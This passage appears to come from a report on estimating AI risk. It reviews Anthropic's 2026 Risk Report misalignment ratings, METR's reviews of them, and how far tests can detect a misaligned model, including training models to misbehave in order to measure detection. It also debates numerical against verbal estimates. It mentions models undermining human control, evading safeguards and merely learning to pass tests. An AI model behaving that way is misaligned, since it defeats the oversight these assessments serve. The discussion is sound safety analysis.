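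Besides misuse, developers have to consider *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives its estimates of this risk in words. It rates severe misalignment that is unknown to the company and present in all contexts as "very unlikely", and says safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" within six months.

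The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

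The risk of a catastrophe of this kind is the product of three probabilities: that the model is able to cause one, that it would try to, and that it would get past the safeguards. If the first is 1%, the risk is at most 1%, even if little is known about the other two. If the first is 50% for a later model, the estimated risk is fifty times higher unless the developer can show that the other two have fallen.

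An assessor can also quantify the doubt about detection. Suppose the assessor gives a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes the tests. If a dangerous model would also pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the 20% only to 18%, but if it would pass 5% of the time, a pass lowers the 20% to about 1%. A developer therefore has to measure how often its tests detect misalignment, for example by training some models to misbehave and checking how many fail the tests.

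*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for advanced AI because they rely on tests of the finished model, whereas aircraft are made safe by engineering decisions throughout their development.

The October review was brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR published it unredacted, with its conclusions unchanged. Anthropic supplied extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was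 very low.

### The dispute over false precision

Critics of such estimates can point to SaferAI's results. Experts who saw the same benchmark tasks disagreed about whether AI would more than double the harm or raise it by a third. The estimates without AI also depend on conflicting data, since one security company's figure for the average ransom payment is about four times another's. People may mistake a figure of $102 million for a measurement and repeat it without the range. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

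The evidence on misalignment is weaker still. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests.

Someone has to decide whether to release a model, with or without numerical estimates of the risk. A company that releases it has judged the expected harm acceptable, even if it never wrote down an estimate. Leaving out the numbers does not remove the uncertainty, and it makes the judgement harder to check. Two readers could agree with every sentence of a report and still differ tenfold about the risk. Suppose the report says that a model is "very unlikely" to be misaligned and that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain the misalignment if it occurs. A reader who takes these phrases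 to mean 5% and 60% puts the chance of uncontained misalignment at 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 80% puts it at 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

Using numbers also helped to locate the disagreement in the pilot study. The two groups differed over whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks, a question researchers can investigate. If both groups had written that AI provides "some uplift", nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

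The objection is therefore stronger against single figures than against ranges. If a regulator allowed $500 million of harm a year from this kind of ransomware, SaferAI's range of $9 million to $1.7 billion could not show whether the harm was within the limit. If the limit were $5 billion, well above the range, the estimate would be some evidence that the harm was acceptable, but not proof, because the range comes from simulated experts, who were less uncertain than the human experts.

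Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical estimates can be shown to be wrong in a way that verbal ones cannot. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics show no rise, researchers have to revise the model. This works for ransomware, which causes losses every year. But optimists and pessimists alike would expect a year to pass without an engineered epidemic, so researchers have to correct those estimates mainly through experiments on the separate stages of an attack.
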